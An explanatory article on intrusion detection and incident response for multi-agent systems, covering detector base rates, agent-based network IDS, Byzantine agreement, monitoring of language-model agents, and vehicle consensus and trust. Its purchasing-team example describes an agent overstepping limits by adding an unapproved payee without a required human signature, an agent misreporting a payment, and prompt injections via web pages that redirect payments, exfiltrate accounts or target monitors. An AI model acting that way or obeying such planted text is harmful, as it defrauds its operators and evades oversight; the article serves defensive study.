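# Intrusion Detection and Incident Response for Multi-Agent Systems

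## What intrusion detection is, and what counts as an intrusion by an agent

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a computer system for attacks or policy violations and raises alerts. For most of the field's history, these systems watched the activity of people and ordinary programs, such as logins, file copies and network connections. A multi-agent system adds robots, vehicles or AI programs that work side by side, exchange messages and choose their own actions. Any of them can break down, fall under an attacker's control, or do something forbidden that nobody asked for. Intrusion detection for such systems means noticing when one of these things has happened. Incident response then means stopping the agents, finding out what they affected, and restoring the system to a state its operators have grounds to trust.

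Automated detection dates from the 1980s. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model, which many later systems drew on, kept a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior and compared new entries in the computer's audit log with it. The hypothesis was that someone who breaks in will use the machine in ways its regular users do not.

### Signatures, profiles and the place of the monitor

Signature detection matches activity against patterns of known attacks. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives the example of an e-mail with the subject line "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, which together identify a known piece of malware. The check is a simple text comparison, so it runs fast and the analyst can see why it raised an alert. But an attacker can evade it by renaming the file freepics2.exe, and a new kind of attack has no pattern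 to match. Because signature matching checks one packet or log entry at a time, it also misses an attack that takes several steps if no single step looks wrong. This is a serious gap when monitoring an agent that works through a long task.

Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. In Scarfone and Mell's example, the profile of an office network shows that web browsing uses an average of 13% of the bandwidth during working hours, and the detector alerts an administrator when the share rises far above that. This method can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also raises false alarms. For example, a monthly maintenance job that moves large files will look like an attack if it didn't run during a two-week training period. A profile that never changes becomes outdated. If the profile updates itself, an attacker can start with a little malicious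 activity and increase it slowly, so that the detector comes to treat it as normal.

Scarfone and Mell list one more method, stateful protocol analysis, which compares traffic with a vendor's description of how a communication protocol should move from one state to the next. Most products combine several methods.

Detectors also differ in where they run. A network-based system monitors traffic passing a point on the network. At an office's internet connection, it might detect one machine trying to reach thousands of others within a minute, as a worm does when it looks for new targets. A host-based system monitors activity inside a single machine, so it might detect a word processor rewriting the password file, which never crosses the network. One network-based system can cover many machines, but most cannot read encrypted traffic. A host-based system monitors more, but the owner has to install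 it on every machine, and an intruder who takes over the machine may switch it off. Two narrower types monitor wireless protocols and unusual traffic flows. A system that can also try to stop what it detects, for instance by cutting the connection, is an intrusion prevention system.

NIST, the US standards institute that published Scarfone and Mell's guide, released a draft revision in 2012. It later retired the draft, saying that the comments it had gathered no longer fitted current technologies or threats. The guide's vocabulary has remained more useful than its threat model, though it fits agents imperfectly because an agent's messages only partly resemble network traffic.

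### A purchasing team made of agents

An agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, similarly defines AI agents as systems that work autonomously on complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change. A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model connected to tools and memory. The model produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of it into tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program such as a search, a file write or a payment.

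Suppose a company uses five language-model agents to handle its office purchasing. The planner splits each request into tasks, the researcher searches the web for suppliers and prices, the buyer places orders and pays, the reviewer checks orders against company rules, and the record-keeper files the paperwork. All five can read and write a shared memory, which keeps notes from one job to the next. Because they exchange messages and share an environment, the five form a multi-agent system. The ordered record of their messages, tool calls and results is called the trace, and it is a detector's main source of evidence.

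Security manuals also use "agent" for the small monitoring program that a host-based system installs on each machine. The purchasing agents, by contrast, are what the detector monitors.

### Three ways to pay the wrong supplier

The buyer sends a $9,600 payment for forty chairs to a bank account that is not on the company's list of approved suppliers. The credentials are valid and the amount is ordinary. The payment could have come about in at least three ways.

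A fault may have caused the wrong payment. The supplier database may have returned the wrong record after a timeout, and the buyer then paid the account in that record. In that case, nobody attacked anything, and the buyer correctly handled the data it received.

It may be a compromise by an adversary. In that case, an attacker planted a false notice on a web page, addressed to any AI program reading it, that a supplier had changed banks. The researcher read the page and copied the new account number into the shared memory, where the buyer found it. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while working is usually called prompt injection. A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an adversary has altered, and here the attacker altered the buyer's behaviour without sending it a message.

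Or it may be uninstructed misbehaviour, meaning harmful or forbidden action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The approved supplier had run out of chairs, the deadline was Friday, and company rules required a human signature for any new supplier. The buyer's credentials allowed it to add a payee, so it added one without the signature and completed the order.

A detector that monitors payments records the same tool call in all three cases. The cases differ earlier in the trace, where there is a database error, a poisoned web page, or a refusal followed by a workaround. Even a complete trace may not establish the cause, because it may contain both the planted line and the pressing deadline. An investigator could delete the planted line and replay the job. If the buyer still adds the payee, the attacker's text was not needed to produce the payment. But a language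 model's output can vary between runs, so one replay is weak evidence, and the investigator would have to compare many runs with and without the line.

The company has to establish the cause because each cause needs a very different repair. If the cause is a fault, the company needs to fix the database tool. After a compromise, restarting the buyer won't help while the false account number is still in the shared memory, and every agent that read the note may also be compromised. After uninstructed misbehaviour, there may be nothing to remove, but a fresh copy of the buyer has the same model and permissions and may do the same thing again unless somebody changes one of them.

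US agencies now make a similar distinction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions, such as unauthorized financial transactions, that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the government's term for advanced AI. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. They treat the AI system as the *source* of a control incident and a computer system or information as the *target* of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

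NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise separates attacks on AI systems from harms due to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". An employee could misuse the purchasing team, for example, by telling the buyer to order a television for the employee's home. The agents would be working as designed, and the offender would be a person with legitimate access. Intrusion detection has dealt with such offenders since its early years.

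Under the older definition, an intrusion generally does not require a hostile outsider. Scarfone and Mell define the incidents that an IDS looks for as violations, or imminent threats of violation, of security and acceptable-use policies. They include authorized users who exceed their privileges, and even a person who mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong computer. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, distinguish between events, adverse events and incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. Deciding whether an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident often takes further analysis. The stray payment is plainly an adverse event. The company learns whether it is also an incident,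 and of which kind, only after the alert, so a detector that alerted only on confirmed incidents would be useless.

The same alert would also appear if the finance department had approved the new supplier that morning and nobody had updated the list. How often such false alarms occur largely determines whether a detector is worth having.

### Measuring a detector

Evaluations of detectors often use four measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Recall is the share of real intrusions that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

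The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless events that trigger alerts, and precision is the fraction of alerts that are true. They are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how often an alert is wrong. When harmless events vastly outnumber intrusions, a detector can have very low precision even if its false positive rate is also very low.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculates how severe the effect is. The base rate is the proportion of cases in which the thing being looked for is present, and the fallacy is to ignore it. Axelsson starts with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

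Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions that each leave traces in about ten records, or about 20 records in total. The same figures could describe a company whose agents take 1,000,000 steps a day, 20 of them malicious, where a step is one message or tool call. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 19 of the 20 malicious steps and about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Its precision would be 19 / 10,019, or about 0.19%. At five minutes an alert, reading the day's alerts would take about 835 hours, which is full-time work for about a hundred people.

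In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

Better recall hardly helps. Raise *r* to 100% and precision climbs from 0.19% to 0.20%. Only *f* has much leverage, as the results for the same million steps show:

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | about 10,000 | 0.19% |
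| 0.1% | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| 0.002% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |

For half of the alerts to be correct, there can be only 19 false alerts to match the 19 correct ones. That is 19 / 999,980, or about 0.002% of harmless steps, roughly one in 50,000. Even that may be too many for the people who read the alerts. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. Axelsson concedes that nobody had run such experiments on security staff, so their exact tolerance is a guess. Having another AI model read the alerts reduces the effort of reviewing them, but not the disruption of responding to them if each one halts the purchasing team.

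Axelsson set a target of one false alarm per 100,000 events and compared it with the published results of the time. Several detectors, including every anomaly detector in the comparison, missed the target by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Some signature detectors came close. But the best-known evaluation, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Those products are long obsolete, but the same formula applies to a language model that reads agent logs.

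It also gives a reason to be careful with headline scores. On a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless steps, the detector described above would raise 950 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. On the million daily steps, the same detector has an F1 of about 0.004, because a much smaller share of the steps are malicious. Precision or F1 on a test set half full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to performance in deployment. Recall and the false positive rate carry over, provided the harmless cases in the test resemble real ones.

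Precision can improve if the detector judges larger units or if the base rate is higher. Axelsson treats the choice of unit as unsettled. If the million steps belong to 10,000 jobs of 100 steps each, and the 20 malicious steps fall within two of those jobs, then a detector that judges whole jobs with the same error rates raises about 100 false alerts a day instead of 10,000. Precision is still only about 2%, and the alert may come after the money has gone. The base rate is also an assumption (Axelsson calls these probabilities subjective). Attacks may be rare while uninstructed misbehaviour is common. If agents broke a rule in one job out of every hundred, about half of the same detector's alerts would be correct, though that much misbehaviour would be a more serious problem than the false alerts.

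### What follows an alert

Older guidance treated incident response as a separate cycle of work for a specialist team. Incidents were fairly rare then, and Nelson and colleagues write that a team usually finished response and recovery within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident response into five stages.

- Prepare: before anything goes wrong, the company limits what each agent can reach, decides who may shut the agents down, and keeps a clean copy of the system to return to.
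- Detect: monitors watch the agents for unexpected activity, and staff check that the monitors themselves still work.
- Respond: staff preserve the trace and other evidence and stop the harmful activity, perhaps through isolation, which means cutting a suspected agent off from the other agents and from its tools.
- Recover: the company verifies that the incident can no longer spread, removes what caused it, such as the false account number in the shared memory, and only then lets the agents resume work.
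- Report: the company informs the parties affected, here the supplier and the bank, as well as the government and the public.

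## A network detector built from cooperating agents, and how watching agents differs

Researchers built intrusion detectors out of agents well before anyone ran teams of language-model agents. Jaydip Sen of Tata Consultancy Services in Kolkata designed one for office networks. *An Agent-Based Intrusion Detection System for Local Area Networks* (2010) gives the full design, and *A Robust and Fault-Tolerant Distributed Intrusion Detection System* (2011) is a shorter version with the same results.

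Earlier distributed detectors gathered data on many machines but usually sent summaries up to a central analyzer. Sen objected that an intruder who captures the analyzer controls the whole system, and that the machines lower down lack the information to identify which details matter elsewhere, so they either discard something important or flood the analyzer. In Sen's design, small monitoring programs called agents run on every host (each computer on the network) and reach conclusions by exchanging messages, without a central analyzer.

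### From local evidence to a shared estimate

The agents reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables that influence one another. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it, and multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete situation:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Sen generated the network from records of known attacks and normal use, cut it into overlapping sections, and gave each group of neighboring agents one section. Detection then runs in four steps.

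1. Some agents collect audit records or traffic data on their own part of the network and publish what they measure.
2. Other agents subscribe to the measurements they need and update their estimates of how likely each type of attack is.
3. Neighboring groups exchange probabilities for the variables that their sections share. The raw logs stay where they are. Exchanges between groups are infrequent, so an agent usually combines fresh local evidence with whatever it last heard from elsewhere.
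4. If the probability of a known attack crosses a threshold, an agent alerts the administrator. If neither normal use nor any known attack crosses its threshold, the agent reports an anomaly. Once the administrator confirms it, the system adds the new attack to its network and can recognize it next time.

A made-up example shows why sharing helps. Suppose somebody is guessing passwords during 1% of hours. A burst of failed logins occurs in 90% of those hours and in 5% of the others. An agent that records such a burst should raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 1% to about 15%, which is too low for an alert. An agent on another host then reports a scan from the same address, which happens in 60% of attack hours and 2% of the others. If the two signs are independent within attack hours and within other hours, the estimate rises to about 85%.

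Sen tested a prototype on 50 workstations with 37 simulated attacks, some of which were not in the agents' knowledge base. Sen built the Bayesian network from 15,000 records in the KDD Cup 1999 collection, a standard dataset at the time. The agents used 5.34% of processor time on average and increased the number of packets on the network by 15%.

| Attack type | Detected by Sen's system | Detected by an earlier distributed system | False positives, Sen's system |
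|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (overloading a machine) | 98.25% | 97.57% | 10.25% |
| Probe (scanning for weak points) | 94.28% | 90.49% | 11.87% |
| User to root (a user seizes full control) | 86.42% | 71.49% | 10.57% |
| Remote to local (an outsider gains local access) | 7.31% | 0.37% | 12.43% |

These numbers are historical, since the data came from the simulated traffic of the 1998 DARPA evaluation and the workstations had Pentium 4 processors. The false positive column is also hard to interpret. Sen reports that the system recognized 97.80% of normal activity as normal, which would leave at most 2.2% of harmless events to be flagged. He does not explain how this fits with the column's figures of 10% to 12%. Even 2.2% would mean about 22,000 false alerts per million harmless events, far too many given how rare intrusions are.

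The failure on remote-to-local attacks matters most for agents. Sen says only that these attacks differ in kind and need a different detection method. The detector probably misses them because many, such as logging in with a guessed password, look like ordinary use of an account.

### Detectors built from agents, and detectors that watch agents

"Agent-based intrusion detection" usually refers to systems like Sen's, in which agents detect intrusions by monitoring logins and packets. With the purchasing team, the company needs to monitor the agents themselves, and the detector could be a short script with no agents in it. A system can also use agents to help monitor other agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector at Uber that monitors employees' AI agents and passes suspicious sessions to another language-model agent for investigation.

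Sen's system also needs to watch its own agents, because an intruder can capture a host that runs some of its detectors. The captured agents could send false probabilities to their neighbors, and the belief exchange would spread the error through the network. Sen added an agent to each host, called a "distributed trust manager", to find captured hosts and cut them off. It relies on a method called Byzantine agreement. Scarfone and Mell also warn that attackers often target the detection system itself.

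### Byzantine agreement

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease ask how several computers can agree when some of them may send different false messages to different recipients. They picture generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and communicate by messenger. One general, the leader, sends an order. All loyal generals must obey the same order, and if the leader is loyal, it must be the order the leader sent.

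With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to cope with *f* traitors, so three hosts cannot cope with one. Suppose host A tells B to block a suspicious address, and C tells B that A said to allow it. Either C is lying or A sent conflicting orders, and B cannot tell which. B must block the address because A may be honest. But if A is the traitor and told C to allow the address, C must allow it for the same reason, and the two honest hosts do opposite things.

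Adding a fourth host, D, solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, each of them forwards what it received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of its three values.

- If D is the traitor, A sends "block" to everyone and D passes on "allow". B and C each hold block, block and allow, so both block the address, as A ordered.
- If A is the traitor, it might send "block" to B and C and "allow" to D. The three honest hosts exchange what they received, so each of them holds block, block and allow, and all three block the address.

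Tolerating two traitors takes seven hosts and another round of relaying, because the hosts must also check the relayed reports. This raises the number of messages from 9 to 156.

Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 limit. If A signs "block" for B and "allow" for C, then B and C can compare the two orders and prove that A sent both. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages can let the loyal participants agree however many traitors there are.

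Sen's trust managers use signed messages. Every host takes a turn as leader and reports whether it is safe, and the others sign and forward the report. A host that sends nothing counts as compromised or dead. If a host reports to only some of the others, they can accuse it and have it tested. If it sends contradictory reports, the others can detect this from its signatures. In 50 trials with simulated attacks on some of the hosts, the others identified and isolated the compromised ones every time, in 15 seconds on average and 35 at most.

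In the remaining case, a captured host sends the same false report to everyone. The other hosts can catch it only if the report contradicts the majority, so the scheme also needs most hosts to be honest. A captured host that keeps reporting itself safe contradicts no other host, and Sen concedes that the scheme may miss it. Sen argues that such a host is doing no damage at that point, and still concludes that the scheme can identify compromised hosts "in all possible cases". But the host could still be sending its neighbors false probabilities about attacks, and Sen describes no test of this.

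Agreement ensures only that everyone uses the same value. Lamport and colleagues make this point about faulty input devices, and it also applies to a false account number in the purchasing team's shared memory. All five agents could agree on the number and still pay the wrong account.

Voting is also harder to apply to language-model agents because it relies on healthy machines producing the same output from the same input, and two healthy agents may answer the same question differently. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical guarantees assume a fixed number of traitors, while malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent, and concludes that the guarantees do not apply to networks of such agents. That conclusion seems too strong, because ordinary code can still use the protocol to ensure that every agent holds the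 same payment record. But if all five agents run on the same model, one planted sentence may compromise them all at once, in a way that no voting rule can correct.

Some researchers weight the votes instead. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) finds that language-model agents are more skeptical of wrong messages than traditional agents, and reports good results from weighting each agent's contribution by its confidence, even when 85.7% of the agents were faulty. This is consistent with the 3*f* + 1 limit, because the limit concerns a guarantee against every possible lie, while an experiment tests only the lies its designers tried. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that a malicious agent can also lie about its confidence.

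### How watching agents differs from watching a network

| | Network intrusion detection | Monitoring language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector observes | Packets, connections and traffic flows | Messages, tool calls, results and written reasoning |
| What defines normal | Protocol rules and typical traffic | The current task and the company's rules for it |
| How long a signature lasts | Until an attacker changes the bytes | Until somebody rewords the instruction |
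| Who the intruder is | Often an outsider | Usually a holder of valid credentials |
| How trouble spreads | From machine to machine, through software flaws and stolen passwords | From agent to agent, through ordinary messages and shared memory |
| What a block costs | Usually a lost connection | An unfinished job, stalled teammates and perhaps a workaround |

Several rows of the table show differences of degree. For example, network defenders dealt with insiders who had valid passwords long before language models existed. The larger change is in what the detector observes, and it explains much of the remaining contrast.

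*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sets out to tidy some code, reads a malicious web page, and inserts a backdoor instead. A monitor inside the agent's software records a successful "execute script" call, and one in the operating system records a shell program writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but they would look the same if the agent had done its job. The Uber team had the same difficulty with security tools that recorded file writes without the request behind them, so their sensor collects the user's prompt and the agent's reasoning along with its tool calls. Having the request next to the actions makes a mismatch plain, such as when a user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads the machine's private login keys and then contacts a website.

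*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies go to which site, so each layer enforces rules using information it has. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between to enforce a rule such as "buy only what the office needs".

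Reading prompts can also give earlier warning. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that older security logs record events after they happen, whereas an attacker's prompt reveals the goal before the agent acts, and that each later step can only lose information about that goal. This argument works when the attack arrives in the prompt, but in the wrong-supplier payment, the employee's request was innocent and the false notice came from a web page halfway through the job. There is also no attacker's prompt to find when an agent misbehaves without being instructed to.

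An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not be the cause of what the agent did. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, distinguishes an agent's own report from a record made by a gateway or an outside system. A second source is not necessarily independent, since both may share a weakness or be under the same control. Suppose the buyer reports that a payment failed, but the company's payment gateway recorded sending it and the bank confirmed receipt. If those two outside records are sufficient evidence under the company's rules, the monitor can treat the payment as made, and it should log the contradiction as a separate finding.

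Normal behavior is also harder to define for agents. An e-mail protocol has the same rules for everyone, but downloading 400 invoices is normal during a year-end audit and alarming when the task is to order chairs. Fixed lists of commands don't solve this. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor limited to git would fail as soon as the agent reached a similar result with other tools. Brömme instead proposes writing down what each process requires, such as human approval before a sensitive tool call, and checking the trace against those requirements. If the approval log was down, the monitor marks the approval "unknown". If the log was working but contains no approval, the monitor marks it "unobserved", since someone may have given approval by phone. This is a careful way to avoid false accusations, but the proposal is conceptual and Brömme has not tested it.

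Signatures were always fragile, since renaming a file could defeat one. An attacker targeting agents can word the same request in many ways. A filter for "our bank details have changed" will miss "please use the new remittance information below" or a Portuguese translation. Signatures still work for things with a fixed form, such as the address of a known malicious website or the standard format of a password key.

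The intruder usually has valid credentials because the company gave them to the agent. Even the outside agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used valid credentials. Brömme connects this to an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for somebody who has none. The buyer that pays an attacker's account is a confused deputy. Checking its password would not reveal this, so the monitor has to check whose request the buyer is carrying out.

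Problems also spread through permitted channels. A network detector can count a worm's connections, but a false note in the shared memory spreads when other agents read it, as they are meant to. Cutting off the researcher at that point leaves the other four agents exposed.

Blocking has drawbacks in both settings, but stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave an order placed and unpaid, with the reviewer and record-keeper waiting. Agents can obstruct each other even without security measures. When Zheng and colleagues monitored six agents writing software together, some were stuck waiting for others or repeatedly retrying because of locked files. An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same resource, which Brömme treats as a warning sign in itself. Li and colleagues accepted missing some attacks to reduce false alarms, because every false alarm at Uber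 could trigger an expensive investigation.

### What carries over

Older tools remain useful, especially when their records are connected to the agent's task. AgentSight uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, to record the agent's exchanges with its language model and the actions that follow on the machine. It links the two by checking which program started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and whether file names or addresses in the reply reappear in the action.

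Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that had to download and build a program. The project's instructions led to a web page whose hidden text made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the task. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three other jobs. This was a single demonstration, so it does not provide a false positive rate.

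Allowlists, which are lists of permitted actions or recipients, carry over almost unchanged. A list of approved bank accounts would stop the $9,600 payment to a stranger whether the cause was a fault, an attack or the buyer's own shortcut. Network logs can show that an agent contacted a server missing from its trace. The rule that a monitored machine should have no control over its monitor also carries over, but it protects less than it used to. Brömme warns that if the monitor is a language model, a document it reads can contain instructions aimed at it. The agent that wrote the document may have followed every rule. Brömme therefore recommends that a language model reading such material have no power to change the rules, the stored evidence or the alerts, which would limit the harm it could do if it were fooled.

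### A permitted payment for a forbidden reason

Suppose an AI purchasing agent can buy the same forty chairs from two approved suppliers, one charging $8,900 and the other charging $9,600 but delivering two days sooner. Company rules let the agent choose either supplier, based only on price and delivery. The more expensive supplier has hidden a line on its web page telling AI purchasing agents to choose it. The agent buys from that supplier and records "faster delivery" as the reason.

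A network detector records an encrypted connection to the usual bank, and a host sensor records the usual payment program. The payee is on the allowlist, and the agents would all agree on the amount and the recipient. The only suspicious evidence is in the trace, which shows that the buyer read the hidden line before choosing.

Even so, the trace does not prove that the line changed the decision. Brömme would require a traceable path from the untrusted text to a departure from the rules, and would still treat the result as a hypothesis. Here the path exists, but the payment breaks no rule that a monitor could check without knowing the buyer's reason. Even replaying the job many times might not show whether the line caused this payment. If the buyer picked the expensive supplier in nine of ten runs with the line and three of ten without it, the line probably affects the choice, but the buyer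 might have made this particular payment anyway.

The company could make the problem easier by adding a rule it can check, such as sending any order to a person if the supplier's page contains instructions to AI agents. That would catch this payment, as long as the detector recognizes the instruction however the supplier words it. It would also delay some orders that the buyer would have placed anyway.

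## Robots and vehicles that check one another

A monitor can record that an agent paid a supplier, but it may not be able to record why. Robots are easier to monitor in this respect, because their movements are visible and their designers can often specify exactly how they should move. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2011) describes a detector for robots that share a space, such as forklifts in a warehouse or automated cars on a highway. It treats a robot as an intruder if the robot breaks the common rules of movement, whether it has failed or somebody has reprogrammed it. Each robot monitors its neighbors and exchanges findings with the others, without a central control room.

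### Inferring a car that the observer cannot see

On the example highway, traffic drives on the right. A car speeds up to its limit if its lane is free. If another car blocks the lane ahead, the car behind moves one lane to the left when there is room and otherwise slows down. It returns to the right when it can, and it never overtakes on the right. The rules allow four maneuvers (fast, slow, left and right). The correct one depends on the car's lane and whether other cars occupy the areas in front of it, behind it and on either side.

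Each maneuver is evidence about the car's surroundings. A car that moves left to overtake should have another car in front of it. If that space is empty, the driver has broken a rule. But an observing car often sees only part of the space, so its monitor has to infer what is in the rest. The monitor repeats four steps for every neighboring car.

1. It lists the maneuvers that the rules could allow, given what the observer can see. For any area out of view, it considers both possibilities, a car and no car.
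2. It predicts the path that each maneuver would produce, using a model of how the neighbor accelerates and steers.
3. It compares the predictions with the neighbor's actual path and keeps the maneuvers that match within a set tolerance.
4. It works backward from those maneuvers to the hidden areas, marking where a car must be present or absent for the neighbor's behavior to be lawful. If no explanation remains, it classifies the neighbor as uncooperative.

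Suppose a red car moves left, which is lawful only if another vehicle was within 40 meters ahead of it. A blue car behind detects that the first 15 meters are empty, but a truck blocks its view of the rest. Its monitor infers that the move was lawful only if there was a vehicle between 15 and 40 meters ahead, and marks the red car "uncertain". A green car in another lane detects a van 20 meters ahead of the red car. Once the green car shares its map, the blue car can confirm that the red car's move was lawful.

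Now suppose there is no van, and no observer can see the whole stretch. The blue car's map still requires a car between 15 and 40 meters. The green car sees that the road beyond 25 meters is empty, so its map requires a car between 0 and 25. A yellow car sees that the road between 10 and 30 meters is empty, so its map requires a car in the first 10 meters or the last 10. No position satisfies all three maps, so together the observers can show that the red car broke the rule, although none of them could have shown this alone.

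### Agreeing on a set of places

Fagiolini and colleagues call their method for combining the maps set-valued consensus, because the cars agree on a set of possible places instead of a single number. In each round, every car receives its neighbors' sets and keeps only the places that appear in all of them:

new set = own set ∩ neighbor 1's set ∩ neighbor 2's set ∩ …

The order in which a car receives the maps doesn't affect the result, and neither does receiving the same map twice. Otherwise, on a network where a message can arrive by several routes, a repeated report would count as extra evidence. Fagiolini and colleagues prove that if the communication network is connected, every car reaches the result that a central observer with all the maps would reach. This takes at most as many rounds as there are links between the two cars farthest apart on the network.

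In one simulation, a car kept driving fast in the second lane although the lane to its right was free. Four cars watched it, and none could detect the violation on its own. Two detected it after two rounds of messages, and the other two by the third. This shows the method works as designed, but the simulations give no false positive rate, and the method was not tested on real roads.

The tolerance also limits what the monitors can detect. If a car accelerates slightly too gently, the deviation may be smaller than the error of the observers' sensors. If the designers tighten the tolerance below that error, the monitors will start to flag cars that are behaving correctly as intruders.

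The purchasing team's monitor could look for a missing human signature in the same way, by combining the approval log with the e-mail system and the finance department's records.

### One false map is enough

The proof assumes that the monitors send each other truthful messages. Fagiolini and colleagues suggest that trusted software could guarantee this. They also assume that no robot covers for another, and they leave the problem of false reports to later work.

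This is a demanding assumption because the merging rule lets any single map override the others, so one dishonest car can cause two kinds of error. If the green car falsely reports an empty road ahead of the red car, the van disappears from the shared map and every car wrongly concludes that the red car broke the rules. If the green car invents a van in a place that no other car can see, it makes a real violation look justified.

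*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes a later system, CAD, that accounts for vehicles sending false data. Vehicles still broadcast maps of occupied, free and invisible areas, but CAD checks the maps for contradictions. If one vehicle marks a patch of road as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is faulty or malicious, and the merged map labels the patch "unknown". To tell which vehicle is at fault, the vehicles need observations from others nearby or some record of which vehicles have been reliable.

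### Opinions that leave room for ignorance

*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a car that wants to merge at an intersection where it cannot see the oncoming traffic. A roadside unit, a fixed post with sensors and a radio, reports a gap. The report may give the gap's position to within centimeters and still be dangerously wrong, because a faulty sensor may have missed a car in the gap.

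The mechanism uses subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that separates doubt from lack of evidence. An opinion about a yes-or-no statement has three parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, with *b* + *d* + *u* = 1. It also has a base rate *a*, the probability that one would assume without any evidence. The expected value is:

*P* = *b* + *a u*

*PaTAS* (2025), which applies the same logic to neural networks, gives the formulas for turning evidence into an opinion. With *r* observations in favor of the statement and *s* against it:

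*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

In Müller and colleagues' version, *W* is the number of possible answers, so it is 2 for a yes-or-no statement. For the statement "this vehicle's reports are reliable", with a base rate of 0.5, a vehicle with no history has an uncertainty *u* of 1 and an expected value of 0.5. A vehicle with 49 correct and 49 false reports has the same expected value, but its uncertainty is only 0.02. One more report would change the opinion of the new vehicle a lot but hardly affect the opinion of the other.

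There are two rules for combining opinions from two sources. Average fusion suits sources that have observed the same thing:

*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂), *u* = 2*u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂)

Cumulative fusion suits independent evidence, and lowers the uncertainty as the evidence adds up:

*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂), *u* = *u*₁*u*₂ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

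Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. Both rules multiply each source's belief by the other source's uncertainty, so the more certain source has more influence.

### How trust rises and falls

Vehicles and roadside units send their observations through a broker, a server that the mobile network operator would run. Each successful exchange adds one favorable observation to the record of everyone involved, and a vehicle that proves right in a dispute gets a larger bonus. Repeated successes within the same group are not independent, so the mechanism averages part of that evidence instead of adding all of it. Trust also gradually gives way to uncertainty, because a sensor that worked last year may have deteriorated.

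If reports conflict, the receiving vehicle alerts the broker. The broker temporarily revokes the digital certificates of all the vehicles and roadside units involved and then works to resolve the dispute.

1. It multiplies the belief and disbelief in each report by the expected trust in its sender, with a further reduction for old or distant observations. Whatever this removes becomes uncertainty.
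2. It calculates the degree of conflict between each pair of reports, which for a yes-or-no statement is |*P*₁ − *P*₂| (1 − *u*₁)(1 − *u*₂). The result is high only when the reports differ and both are fairly certain.
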